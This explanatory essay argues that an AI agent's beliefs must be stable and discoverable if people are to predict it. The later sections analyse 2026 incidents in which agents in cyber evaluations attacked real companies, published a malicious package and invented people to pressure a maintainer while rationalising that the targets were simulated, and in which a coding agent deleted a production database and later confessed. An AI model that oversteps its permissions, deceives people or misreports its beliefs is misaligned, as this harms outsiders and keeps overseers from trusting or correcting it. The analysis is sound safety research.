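# Why an AI system's beliefs must be a reliable guide to its behaviour

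## How beliefs are used to predict an AI system, and why they must be reliable

In philosophy and in artificial intelligence, a belief is a state that represents how the world is and helps to explain what its holder does. Here the word covers both states inside a system and states that an observer attributes to it, and its use does not imply that the system is conscious. People often use beliefs to predict one another. Someone who wants milk and thinks the shop shuts at six will set out before six, and a neighbour who knows both things can predict the trip without knowing anything about brains. Researchers apply the same method to AI systems. Many of these are language models, neural networks that engineers train to continue text and then usually train further to follow instructions. An agent is a system that chooses actions affecting its surroundings, such as a language model that can run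 commands on a computer. Nobody can test an agent in every situation it will meet, but knowing its beliefs and goals might make it possible to predict what it will do in the untested ones, if its beliefs are good enough to support a prediction.

### Predicting from beliefs and goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the standard description of this method in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which imagines a person playing chess against a computer and trying to guess its next move. The player could use the laws of physics to trace the electrical states through the machine (the "physical stance"), which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. A player who had the program could follow its instructions step by step (the "design stance"), but the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict that way. The player can instead work out which move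 would be best, given the aims of chess and the information the computer has, and expect the computer to make that move (the "intentional stance").

The computer's information, including any misinformation, matters as much as its goal. A player who thinks the computer has data on his weakness for trading knights for bishops will predict different moves from a player who thinks it has none. Dennett acknowledged that such predictions can fail. The observer may be unable to find out what information the computer has, the information and goals may not single out one best move, or the computer may have a flaw and play badly. He noted that when a prediction fails, people first revise their view of what the other party knew, and only later doubt its rationality.

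Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) sets out the steps for predicting a system from its beliefs. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and its purpose, and then works out what it ought to want. The observer then predicts that the system will act to further its goals based on its beliefs. At first, the observer assumes that the system is perfectly rational and believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available, then revises these assumptions as the evidence requires. A false belief has to be explained by a special history, such as a lie that the system had good reason to trust. Dennett also makes the much stronger claim that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. Views like this, on which having beliefs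 amounts to being interpretable as having them, are usually called interpretationism.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He called it useful when it helps someone understand the machine's behaviour or repair it. He argued that ascribing beliefs can be useful even when an observer has a program's complete code and could in principle simulate its behaviour in any environment. The observer usually still cannot see the program's current state, and the simulation might run a billion times too slowly or require facts about the environment that nobody has. McCarthy added that ascribing beliefs may yield general statements about behaviour that no finite number of simulations could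 yield. This last reason is the important one for a system that will keep meeting new situations.

McCarthy's best-known example is a thermostat, to which he ascribed three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or all right) and one goal. He admitted that this gains very little. A fault in his own central heating makes a better case for ascribing beliefs. The upstairs of his house was too hot, and he asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly "believed" that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat wrongly "believed" that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was wrong. A valve had stuck, so the controller could not shut off the flow. Ascribing beliefs gave McCarthy a short list of possible faults that a plumber could check.

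*Are Beliefs an Epi-Phenomenon?* (1972), an earlier note from McCarthy's files, gives an example of using beliefs to predict behaviour in a situation that has never come up. Its author has written many cheques, and none has put him in jail, so nothing in his direct experience confirms his belief that writing one for a new twin-engined aeroplane would get him into trouble. A psychologist who had only a record of his past responses to shop assistants would have little basis for predicting whether he will buy the aeroplane, but one who knew what he believed about banks could predict that he will not.

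### A folder that may be real

Numbers make such predictions sharper. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The expected utility of an action is the value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that it will occur. Suppose that an agent is tidying a disk and finds a folder that may be only a test copy. If it deletes a copy it gains 1. If it deletes the real folder it loses 99. Leaving the folder alone gains and loses nothing. Write *p* for the agent's credence that the folder is a copy. Then:

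expected utility of deleting = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−99) = 100*p* − 99

This is above zero only when *p* exceeds 0.99. An agent with a credence of 0.95 would expect to lose 4 by deleting the folder. An observer who knows that credence and the stakes can therefore predict that the agent will not delete it, even without having watched the agent handle such a folder before.

The observer needs the credence only roughly, since all that counts is which side of 0.99 it falls on. The stakes matter just as much. If deleting the real folder cost 9, the threshold would drop to 0.9, and the same credence of 0.95 would now predict deletion. Working backwards is harder. An agent that leaves the folder might have a credence of 0.95 and fear a loss of 99, or a credence of 0.6 and fear a loss of 9, and its restraint looks the same either way. (The section on a medical AI describes a proof that behaviour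 can leave beliefs open in this manner.)

Wilder, a computer scientist who writes on the psychology of language models, cites Savage's theorem in decision theory as a reason to expect a real system to behave as if it had numbers like these. The theorem shows that an agent whose preferences are coherent enough must act as if it were maximising expected utility under some assignment of probabilities, which can be called its beliefs. Wilder puts at the opposite extreme an agent so disordered that an observer can't use its response to one situation to predict its response to the next. Nobody could usefully describe that agent as believing anything. Real systems lie somewhere in between, and how useful it is to describe them as having beliefs depends on where.

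### The argument

What follows is a reconstruction. Dennett, McCarthy and more recent writers supply its parts, but none of them sets it out in this form.

1. AI systems that act in the world will meet situations in which nobody has tested them.
2. In those situations, people predict and interpret what a system does by way of its beliefs and goals.
3. This works only if the system's beliefs are determinate (there is a fact about what it believes), stable (they do not shift without a reason), used in action, and open to discovery by an observer.
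4. So if people are to foresee and interpret what such a system does, its beliefs must be determinate, stable, used in action and open to discovery.

The "must" states a requirement. It leaves open whether any existing system meets it.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the study of AI systems should cover their beliefs and goals, because it is not enough to find out which concepts are active inside a network. If the concept of war is active, the system may believe that a war has broken out, or it may have war as a goal, and these call for very different responses. Chalmers expects AI systems to follow at least some version of the principle that a system that wants something will act in ways it believes will get it what it wants, even if their psychology is otherwise very unlike ours. He thinks this principle is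 plausibly part of what believing and wanting are, and it is why knowing a system's beliefs or goals helps to predict what it will do.

We can use the same reasoning in reverse to interpret an action after it happens. Suppose the agent has deleted a real folder. It may have believed the folder was a copy, or it may have known the folder was real and placed no value on the contents. An engineer who learns that the agent was mistaken will look at what information it had. If the agent did not care about the contents, the problem is worse, and better file labels will not solve it.

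The folder example also shows what happens when each of the conditions on beliefs fails. In the case of determinacy, the agent reports a credence of 0.95 when asked whether the folder is a copy, but a credence of 0.002 when asked whether it is real, which implies a credence of 0.998 that it is a copy. Deleting the folder has an expected utility of −4 on the first answer and +0.8 on the second. If nothing else about the agent settles which credence is right, the observer has no credence to reason from and cannot predict whether the agent will delete the folder.

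Or the agent has a definite credence of 0.95 when the observer asks, but ten minutes later, after someone has reworded its instructions without adding any fact about the folder, its credence is 0.995 and it deletes the folder. The observer predicted the wrong action despite being right about the belief when they asked. A stable belief can still change in response to evidence. If the agent opens the folder and finds a note reading "backup, safe to remove", its credence should rise, and an observer who knows about the note can allow for that. McCarthy's criteria for a good ascription likewise include that beliefs change in a reasonable way as new information arrives, and not too fast.

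A credence can also be definite and steady but have no effect on what the agent does. Suppose the agent's credence stays at 0.95, and it reports this whenever asked, but it removes every folder whose name begins with "tmp" through a routine that doesn't use the credence. The observer would have predicted the agent's behaviour better by studying the routine. How well beliefs predict decisions in real models is an empirical question, and the section on predicting sixteen answers from one inferred belief gives some of the evidence.

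Finally, the agent may have a stable credence of 0.995 that drives its behaviour but report 0.95 to the observer. The observer could predict the agent's behaviour correctly from its actual credence, but does not know it. One way around this is to read the agent's beliefs from the network's internal activity, which a later section discusses along with four standards that philosophers have proposed for counting an internal state as a belief.

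### True beliefs and predictive beliefs

In this argument, a belief is reliable if an observer can use it to predict what the system will do. This sense is easily confused with the ordinary one, in which a reliable belief is one that is likely to be true.

A false belief can be reliable in this predictive sense. Suppose the folder is real, but the agent has a steady credence of 0.995 that it is a copy, and the observer knows this. The observer will correctly predict that the agent will delete the folder, and may have time to save the files first. Dennett had already included misinformation among the things a chess player should consider, and McCarthy explicitly called an account of a machine's beliefs "good" if it fits our idea of what that machine would believe, whether or not the beliefs are true.

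A true belief may be useless for predicting what an agent does. Suppose the agent rightly has a credence of 0.02 in "copy", but the routine for "tmp" folders removes the folder anyway. The agent would get full marks on a test of its knowledge, but an observer who relied on that test would have wrongly expected the folder to survive.

Whether a system's beliefs are true still matters, for two reasons. First, an agent that mistakes one folder for another can cause a disaster even if an observer correctly predicts it. Second, true beliefs are easier to guess. In Dennett's method, an observer starts by assuming that the system believes the relevant truths available to it, so the fewer strange errors the system makes, the less the observer has to learn about that particular system. If its beliefs are very strange but stable, only someone who has already worked out what they are can predict its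 behaviour.

### Whether language models have beliefs at all

If language models have no beliefs, asking for reliable ones makes no sense. Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London, is the best-known source of this objection. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he imagines Alice asking her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, then asking a program built on a language model. Both answer Burundi. Bob believes his answer, but the model at the core of the program computes which words are likely to come next, and knowing that "Burundi" tends to come after certain words is different from knowing where Burundi is. Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole program has beliefs, but he concludes that a simple question-answering program does not. He argues that a system has beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in light of evidence from the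 world, which this program cannot do.

Shanahan left room for other kinds of system. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that he was making a point about the proper use of the word "belief", not a metaphysical denial. He thinks the word is most naturally used to make sense of creatures that go and find something out and then act differently. A simple chatbot cannot go and check whether a pot is full. But the word needs fewer caveats as engineers add images, web pages, the ability to run code, and eventually a robot's body. By that standard the folder agent does fairly well, because it can list the files, check their dates and drop its plan to delete. Shanahan still urges caution because such systems work so differently from people, but his objection is weakest against agents, which are the subject of this argument.

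Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if ascribing them to it predicts its behaviour well enough. Goldstein and Levinstein defend this kind of everyday psychology for language models against several sceptical challenges, but grant that the data are not decisive. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) is more cautious. It treats people's habit of ascribing mental states to language models as evidence, though further facts could overturn it. It considers this evidence good enough for undemanding states such as belief and desire, but calls for much more care with consciousness.

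One can also avoid the dispute over whether AI systems really have beliefs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, introduces the term "quasi-belief" for this purpose. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a system that believes it. Interpretationists offer the same condition as a theory of what belief is, but Chalmers uses it only to define his term, and so takes no position on whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. The argument about prediction works equally well with "quasi-belief" in place of "belief". Dennett made much the same point about his chess computer in 1971, saying that the calculation comes out the same whether its states are called beliefs or "belief-analogues".

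The drawback is that quasi-beliefs are very easy to have. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers conceding that they are "cheap", since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has some. Congdon's own, more serious objection is that a language model's quasi-beliefs reverse as soon as it is told to play a villain. If a single prompt can do that, he argues, the notion is of limited use, and it might be better to speak of what a model predicts and what it steers towards.

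Beliefs that are easy to ascribe can still be useful for prediction, as the vacuum cleaner's map is when it tells the owner where the machine will go. Congdon's point about the villain raises a real difficulty about the stability of a model's beliefs, but dropping the word "belief" would not remove it, because a prediction that changes with the prompt is no easier to use. Chalmers suggests that a model has a false belief if it keeps giving the same wrong answer. If its answer depends on how someone puts the question, he says, it has no stable belief on the matter, though it may have beliefs relative to a context. One could therefore ascribe beliefs to a model together with its instructions, or with its whole conversation so far, and Wilder lists both among the candidates for what holds the beliefs. This would help an observer who knows exactly which instructions the folder agent will run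 under. It would be less help in predicting the agent's behaviour under new instructions, which are among the most common untested situations.

### Whether testing and safeguards could do the job

A practical engineer may see no need for a view about what the agent believes. Without one, the engineer can still run the agent on ten thousand folders and count the mistakes, keep backups, and make the agent ask a person before it deletes anything.

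The engineer is right about a good deal. A backup protects the files whatever the agent's credence is, and for a system with a narrow job, testing may cover nearly everything that will come up. Chalmers accepts that one could in principle explain and predict all of a system's behaviour from its algorithm, and that such an explanation will often predict better than one in terms of beliefs. But he thinks people could not understand such an explanation, and that it would not show why the system acted or generalise across cases that differ in detail. He also does not think that knowing a system's beliefs would make it safe, since a sophisticated system could find ways to evade a log of its thoughts. He calls the method one useful tool among others.

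Testing has another weakness besides the number of possible situations. Applying a test result to the real task assumes that the test and the task are alike in whatever governs the agent's choice, including what the agent believes. Suppose that all ten thousand test folders were obvious copies, and that the agent correctly deleted each one with a credence above 0.99 that it was a copy. The engineer still doesn't know what the agent does at 0.95. If the testers had tried to include real-looking folders, the agent might have recognised the exercise as a test and concluded that those folders were copies too. To know whether the test was fair, the engineer needs to know what the agent believed about the situation.

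Some safeguards also depend on the agent's beliefs, though to a lesser extent. A rule that the agent must ask before deleting anything important works only if the agent can tell what is important. A backup doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, which is a reason to prefer safeguards of that sort where they exist, but nobody can restore a sent email or a completed payment from a copy. The argument for reliable beliefs is therefore strongest for agents with wide powers whose actions are hard to undo, and rather weak for a program that sorts photographs.

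### Incoherent people and incoherent models

Wilder thinks some standard of rational belief is necessary, though he agrees that nobody fully meets it. People hold contradictory beliefs and misjudge probabilities, yet they predict one another well enough to run shops and keep appointments. But any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences, so ascribing beliefs and preferences without any limits predicts nothing. He reports that strong language models come close to the standard on simple decision tasks but do not fully meet it.

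The comparison with people does show that we can't expect perfect coherence. If the folder agent's answers imply a credence of 0.95 under one wording of the question and 0.93 under another, it is incoherent, but the prediction still holds. The prediction becomes unreliable when the two answers fall on opposite sides of 0.99. Prediction requires coherence only where a decision depends on it, and regular departures are tolerable too, since an observer can learn them. Dennett mentions asylum attendants who manage an obsessively contrary patient by abandoning the intentional stance and relying on the pattern of his responses.

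People are better placed to predict other people than to predict AI systems, because they know from long experience where humans tend to go wrong. Shanahan traces the expectations we have when we talk about beliefs to a mutual understanding produced by a shared evolutionary heritage. We have no such understanding with a language model, and it may be inconsistent where no human would be. That seems a reason to measure a model's coherence more carefully than we would a colleague's.

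In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that whether a model ought to be coherent depends on the model. They distinguish the irrational, which fails to meet norms of rationality, from the arational, to which those norms don't apply. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational. Beliefs, they say, are meant to be true, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. The internal states of a model that has only learned to continue text are instead meant to help it match its training data, which contain contradictions. They conclude that such a model is generally arational, even if it represents the world.

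Further training can turn a model's internal states into beliefs. When human raters reward true answers, truth becomes part of what those states are for. A suitable connection to the world through perception could have the same effect, and so could training on text selected for its truth. Models trained further for truthfulness therefore fall under two norms of coherence. Their beliefs must not contradict each other, and their credences must obey the rules of probability, so that the credence in a statement and the credence in its denial add up to 1.

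For the second norm to mean anything, a model must have credences, and Hofweber and colleagues define them from the probabilities that it assigns to its next words. Put the question "Is it the case that *p*?" to the model. Add up the probabilities of all the ways in which it might assent, and call the sum *as*(*p*). Do the same for all the ways of dissenting, and call that *ds*(*p*). The model's credence is then:

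cr(*p*) = *as*(*p*) / (*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*))

If the folder agent gives 0.76 to "yes", 0.04 to "no" and the remaining 0.2 to evasions, its credence that the folder is a copy is 0.76 / 0.80, or 0.95. The definition captures only the beliefs a model reveals when it answers questions. Its proposers say it will not work for a model that has learned to lie, which is the case where an observer would most want it.

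They require such credences to obey the rules of probability because of an argument about accuracy that goes back to the philosopher James Joyce. The score for a set of credences is the sum of the squared distances of each from the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one), so a lower score is better. The agent's credences of 0.95 for "copy" and 0.002 for "real" add up to 0.952. Had it reported 0.974 and 0.026, which add up to 1, it would have scored 0.00135 instead of 0.00250 if the folder is a copy, and 1.8974 instead of 1.8985 if the folder is real. The improvement is tiny, but it occurs in both cases. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the rules of probability, there are others that obey them and score better in every case, so a model that aims at truth has a reason to keep its credences coherent.

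A rational agent should revise its credences as evidence comes in, but Hofweber and colleagues find it unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. They conclude that norms for changing beliefs over time do not yet apply to the models they discuss. This conclusion seems less secure for AI agents. An AI agent that lists the contents of a folder before deciding what to do with it has received something very like evidence. The stability that the argument needs mostly means that an agent's beliefs change in response to this kind of information and to nothing else.

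A model can be subject to a norm and still break it, and the cause can be hard to identify. A contradiction in its answers could be a failure of rationality or an accurate reproduction of contradictory text. To separate these causes, the same group trained a new model from scratch on partly artificial data whose incoherence they could control. Its probabilities largely tracked how incoherent the data were, which they take as a good sign for the norms. When they used existing methods to change a model's beliefs, the results fell far short of how an ideally rational agent would respond to the same new information.

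## Agents that took real systems for test systems

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a participant tries to break into a computer and find a piece of hidden text. AI companies and governments use these exercises to test how well language models could carry out a cyberattack, normally on an invented network where the models can do no harm. In 2026 several models went beyond the exercise and attacked real companies and people. Breaking into a real company is a crime rather than part of the exercise, so any judgement of these models depends heavily on whether they believed their targets were real.

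### Three models and what they took to be true

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed three such incidents on 30 July 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes its review of 141,006 test runs, in six of which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the exercises. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look for the hidden text they had to find.

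According to Anthropic, the connection was already open and no model deliberately tried to escape. Some of the press still reported this as an escape. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out" of an isolated environment, which suggests that they knew where the test ended and chose to go further. The three models had different interpretations of the systems they found.

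Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the models, accounted for four of the six runs. In all four it attacked the same company, which happened to share its name with the invented target. These models write out their reasoning before acting, and in all four runs Opus 4.7 came to describe the company as real in that text. In two runs it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise, and in all four it continued the attack.

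Claude Mythos 5 was planning to publish a malicious software package in a public registry, and wrote that on the real internet this would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was still in a simulation. It did not recognise the authorities behind the websites' security certificates, which were genuine, and it thought the year shown on the computers, 2026, was staged. It published the package, and 15 real systems installed it. Some of these were automated security scanners, which Mythos 5 mistook for scripted characters.

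The third model, an internal research model, was the newest of the three. For most of its run, it treated the real computers it reached as part of the exercise. Late in the run, it realised that a computer it had broken into had no connection with the exercise, concluded that the computer was real, and stopped.

In July, Anthropic attributed most of this to a false but arguably reasonable belief. It said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its makers intend. It was also somewhat encouraged that the newest model had stopped on its own.

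### Anthropic's second account

A month later, Anthropic was less sure of its July explanation. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, names motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task as faults in the models. It leaves open how far the models had worked out that the internet was real, and whether they knowingly disregarded the signs that it was. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) followed on 9 September and withdrew the July explanation. Anthropic now thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

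By then, Anthropic's researchers had replayed the runs from chosen points with altered evidence and interrupted them to question the model. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it published the Mythos 5 record for others to check and gave METR, an independent evaluator, access for a separate investigation.

The research model's decision to stop was unusual. Anthropic replayed the run from that moment for up to ten actions at a time, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had a roughly even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If the same thing kept it going from one stretch to the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

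The model's belief did affect its behaviour, though. It never backed off when the researchers replaced the real company's name with an invented one, and always backed off when they started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real. Of the three cases, this is the closest to a simple false belief, although the model helped produce it. The model had tested at length whether the internet was real and read 31% of the results as signs that it was, while a fresh copy, shown the same results one at a time, read 66% of them that way.

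Opus 4.7 correctly believed that the company it was attacking was real, but its decision to act depended on a false belief that it had permission. When asked during the attack, it said the company was real 89% of the time and that it was authorised to access the system 75% of the time. When the researchers added a registration record showing that the business was years old, the share of replays in which the model acted against the company barely changed, from 69% to 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the share to 23%, most of it harmless reading, and a note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero.

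Even the false belief doesn't fully account for the attack. When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 to divide its credence among several possibilities, it gave an average of 25% to the company being real and unconnected with the exercise. Suppose that winning is worth 1 if the target is fair game, and that attacking an outsider costs *L*. If *r* is the credence that the target is an outsider, the attack has a positive expected utility only when:

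*L* < (1 − *r*) / *r*

With *r* at 0.25, *L* has to be below 3, which means the harm of breaking into a stranger's company would have to be less than three times the value of succeeding in a practice exercise. That seems implausible. Either the model gave the harm very little weight or it didn't consider it. The second seems more likely, since doubts about the company's ownership or the model's own authorisation appeared in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays.

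### How Mythos 5 kept its belief

There is more evidence about Mythos 5, but it is harder to interpret. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the run without the surrounding story, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly called such evidence real in three cases, or about 1% of its actions.

That gap alone does not prove bias. The fresh copies had not heard that they were in a simulation, and someone who has good reason to expect a simulation should read a realistic detail as good stagecraft. Designers of these exercises do put in realistic details. Probability theory gives a rule for how far such an expectation can go:

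odds of "simulated" afterwards = odds before × (probability of the evidence if simulated ÷ probability if real)

Suppose the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each new piece of evidence is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Each piece halves the odds, so after seven the internet is more likely to be real than simulated. This calculation favours the critics because it treats the pieces of evidence as independent, and a designer who fakes one certificate well will probably fake the next one well too. But a run of nearly 1,900 actions supplied far more than seven pieces of evidence, and some of what Mythos 5 had to do, such as looking for money to pay for a phone number, would be very odd in an exercise.

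Mythos 5's answers to questions are stronger evidence of bias, because they acknowledged possible effects on real systems less often even as signs of a real internet accumulated. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that it might be affecting real systems. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and to near zero when the package was published. It then rose to about 40% after the software condensed the record of the run into a summary, which added no new facts. The model was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% against 13%) when the researchers described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read.

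In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. The researchers pointed out that it had said it wouldn't take this step against a real target, and asked why it was going ahead. It replied that the 5% had been a lazy hedge and that the true figure was 1% or 2% at most. By the formula above, a credence of 5% justifies the attack only if *L* is below 19, while the limit is 49 for a credence of 2% and 99 for 1%. The question gave the model no new evidence about the target, but it did press the model to justify going ahead. Across the cases in which the model had admitted some risk, it responded to this kind of challenge by claiming to be certain the target wasn't real 56% of the time, and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

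An observer might then wonder whether Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation affected its behaviour. The researchers made the evidence of a real internet much plainer at the point where the model was about to adopt its plan. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. One line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan in every replay, though in 22% of them the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This pattern fits an agent with a small *L*, which doesn't reach its threshold when it moves from "surely fake" to "possibly real" but does when it is certain the target is real. Anthropic also found weak signs in the model's internal activity that it registered parts of the environment as real while calling them simulated,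 but the tools for reading that activity can produce false descriptions.

An agent may break into a real system because it mistakes the system for a test, because it keeps that belief against the evidence, or because it correctly believes the system is real but carries on anyway. Each case supports a different forecast of what the agent will do next. An agent that is simply mistaken will stop when someone supplies the missing fact. If it interprets each new fact in favour of carrying on, more facts will do little to stop it, and an observer has to know what its reasoning is biased towards as well as what it has seen. If it already believes the system is real, as Opus 4.7 did, the observer needs to find the other belief, or the missing concern, that its decision depends on. One agent can combine these faults, as Mythos 5 did.

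### When the agent knew that people were real

In the same week of July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered an incident in its own testing. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes 122 runs of two exercises with seven models. In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, so a mistaken belief that they were offline could not fully explain the incident.

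AISI could not establish when the agent understood it was acting on real people, or how far it thought it was inside a fiction. iTnews, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, reports that the model mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because keywords and network names happened to match. An agent could make this mistake about who was part of the exercise while knowing that the developers were real.

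How to judge the invented identities depends on whether the agent believed the maintainer was real. If it thought the exercise's designers had scripted the maintainer, it was acting within what it took to be a test, and its fault was misunderstanding its situation. If it knew the maintainer was a person, it was deceiving someone to finish a task. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. This is consistent with both explanations, since fooling a scripted character would also require some covering up.

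The two readings lead to different predictions about how the agent would behave on an ordinary software project where nothing hints at a test. If it acted as it did in July because it believed the people were fictional, it should leave strangers alone. If it knew they were real, it may deceive people whenever a task is hard and they are an obstacle. The agent may also never have considered whether the maintainer was real, in which case its conduct next time will depend on whether something prompts it to ask.

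Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They resumed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, after adding up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of its work so far, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet was real. The model carried on for up to 50 turns, while another program made up the replies so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

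With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every sample with all 16 additions, so predicting its behaviour from its answers would have given the wrong result. Five other models also often attacked in conditions where they said this would harm real people. But when the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in only three models, including Mythos 5.

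Placement may partly explain why AISI's 16 additions failed when one plain line had worked in Anthropic's replays. Anthropic's line was in the latest output, while AISI's additions were in a summary of past work. In another of Anthropic's replays, a reminder of which systems were in scope made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% when three more turns had followed it.

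None of this shows what Mythos 5 believed in July. The answers came from copies that the investigators had stopped and questioned, and a model may judge the same facts differently in the middle of a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not check this. Their results make the uncertainty matter less for predicting behaviour, at least for this model at this point in its task, because it attacked regardless of which answer it gave. The uncertainty still matters for judging whether the model knowingly deceived a person.

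They also give some evidence that the agent never considered the matter. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When Mythos 5 did argue that the maintainer was simulated, its arguments were often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human developers who use such assistants keep the same file, so it is about as likely to be there whether the maintainer is a human or an AI agent, and finding it should not change the odds. All the clearly invalid arguments that the investigators found pointed towards "simulated", whereas we would expect careless reasoning to err in both directions.

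### What a confession can show

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, an American company that makes software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, described the deletion on social media, and Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported it. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for trying out changes. It found a mismatch in its login details and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

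When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote what he called a confession. It listed the safety rules it had broken and admitted that it had "guessed instead of verifying" and had not read Railway's documentation on how volumes behave across environments. It seems to have falsely believed that the volume belonged to staging and that deleting it would affect nothing else, and it had done nothing to check.

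But the confession doesn't establish that the agent held this belief when it acted. An agent that was nearly certain could describe itself afterwards as having guessed, and so could one that thought the odds about even, or one that never asked itself whose data it was. In terms of the folder example, the confession does not supply the credence that an observer would need. It is a text that a model composed after the deletion, in answer to a request for an explanation. (A later section takes up whether even the reasoning text written before an action shows how a model reached its decision.)

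Anthropic's follow-up questions give good reason to doubt the models' accounts of what they believed, because the answers depended so much on how the researchers asked. Opus 4.7 usually said at first that it was authorised to attack the real company. When the researchers asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Under similar pressure, Mythos 5 more often became surer that it was doing no harm. The second answers alone would suggest that Opus 4.7 had known it was acting without permission and that Mythos 5 had been certain it was in a simulation, but the first answers support neither conclusion.

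The researchers also gave the incident records to models that had not produced them. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 admitted to biased reasoning in nearly every sample, although another model had done the reasoning. A model can therefore produce a convincing confession from the written record without access to what the original agent believed. Crane's agent may have done the same with its own record.

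The confession is better evidence of what the agent could recognise once someone had pointed out the deletion than of what it had assumed about the volume beforehand. The agent could name the rules it had broken, so ignorance of them is probably not the explanation. To find out what it had assumed, one could replay the run with the volume plainly labelled as live data and see whether the agent still deletes it, which would be more informative than asking it more questions.

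### Whether the fault lay in the set-up

Much of what happened can be explained without mentioning belief. If the network had been properly sealed, Anthropic's models could not have harmed any company, whatever they believed. PocketOS lost its latest backups along with its data because both were stored in the same volume, and the agent had found a connection that could delete that volume without confirmation. According to Information Age, some critics blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access, and he replied that the agent had found the access itself. He put much of the blame on Railway's design. Railway later recovered the more recent data and changed its system so that the same thing could not happen again.

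Faults in the exercises also helped lead models to outsiders' systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. During the run, it tried eight times to abandon the task with a command that did not work, and it eventually broke into a stranger's machine. When researchers gave the internal research model a working way to quit without penalty, it quit in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. AISI found that mistakes in some of its instructions had led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, though agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

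The set-up does not explain why models in much the same position behaved so differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 AISI runs, one of the 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 runs by the other five models combined. This comparison is rough, since the runs covered two exercises and some had faulty instructions. Replays from a single point in a single run are a better test. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83% of such replays, against 0% to 13% for three other models. The open connections and wide permissions explain how much harm was possible. To explain why one model did the harm and another in its place did not, we have to look at how each interpreted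 its situation and how much it cared about being wrong.

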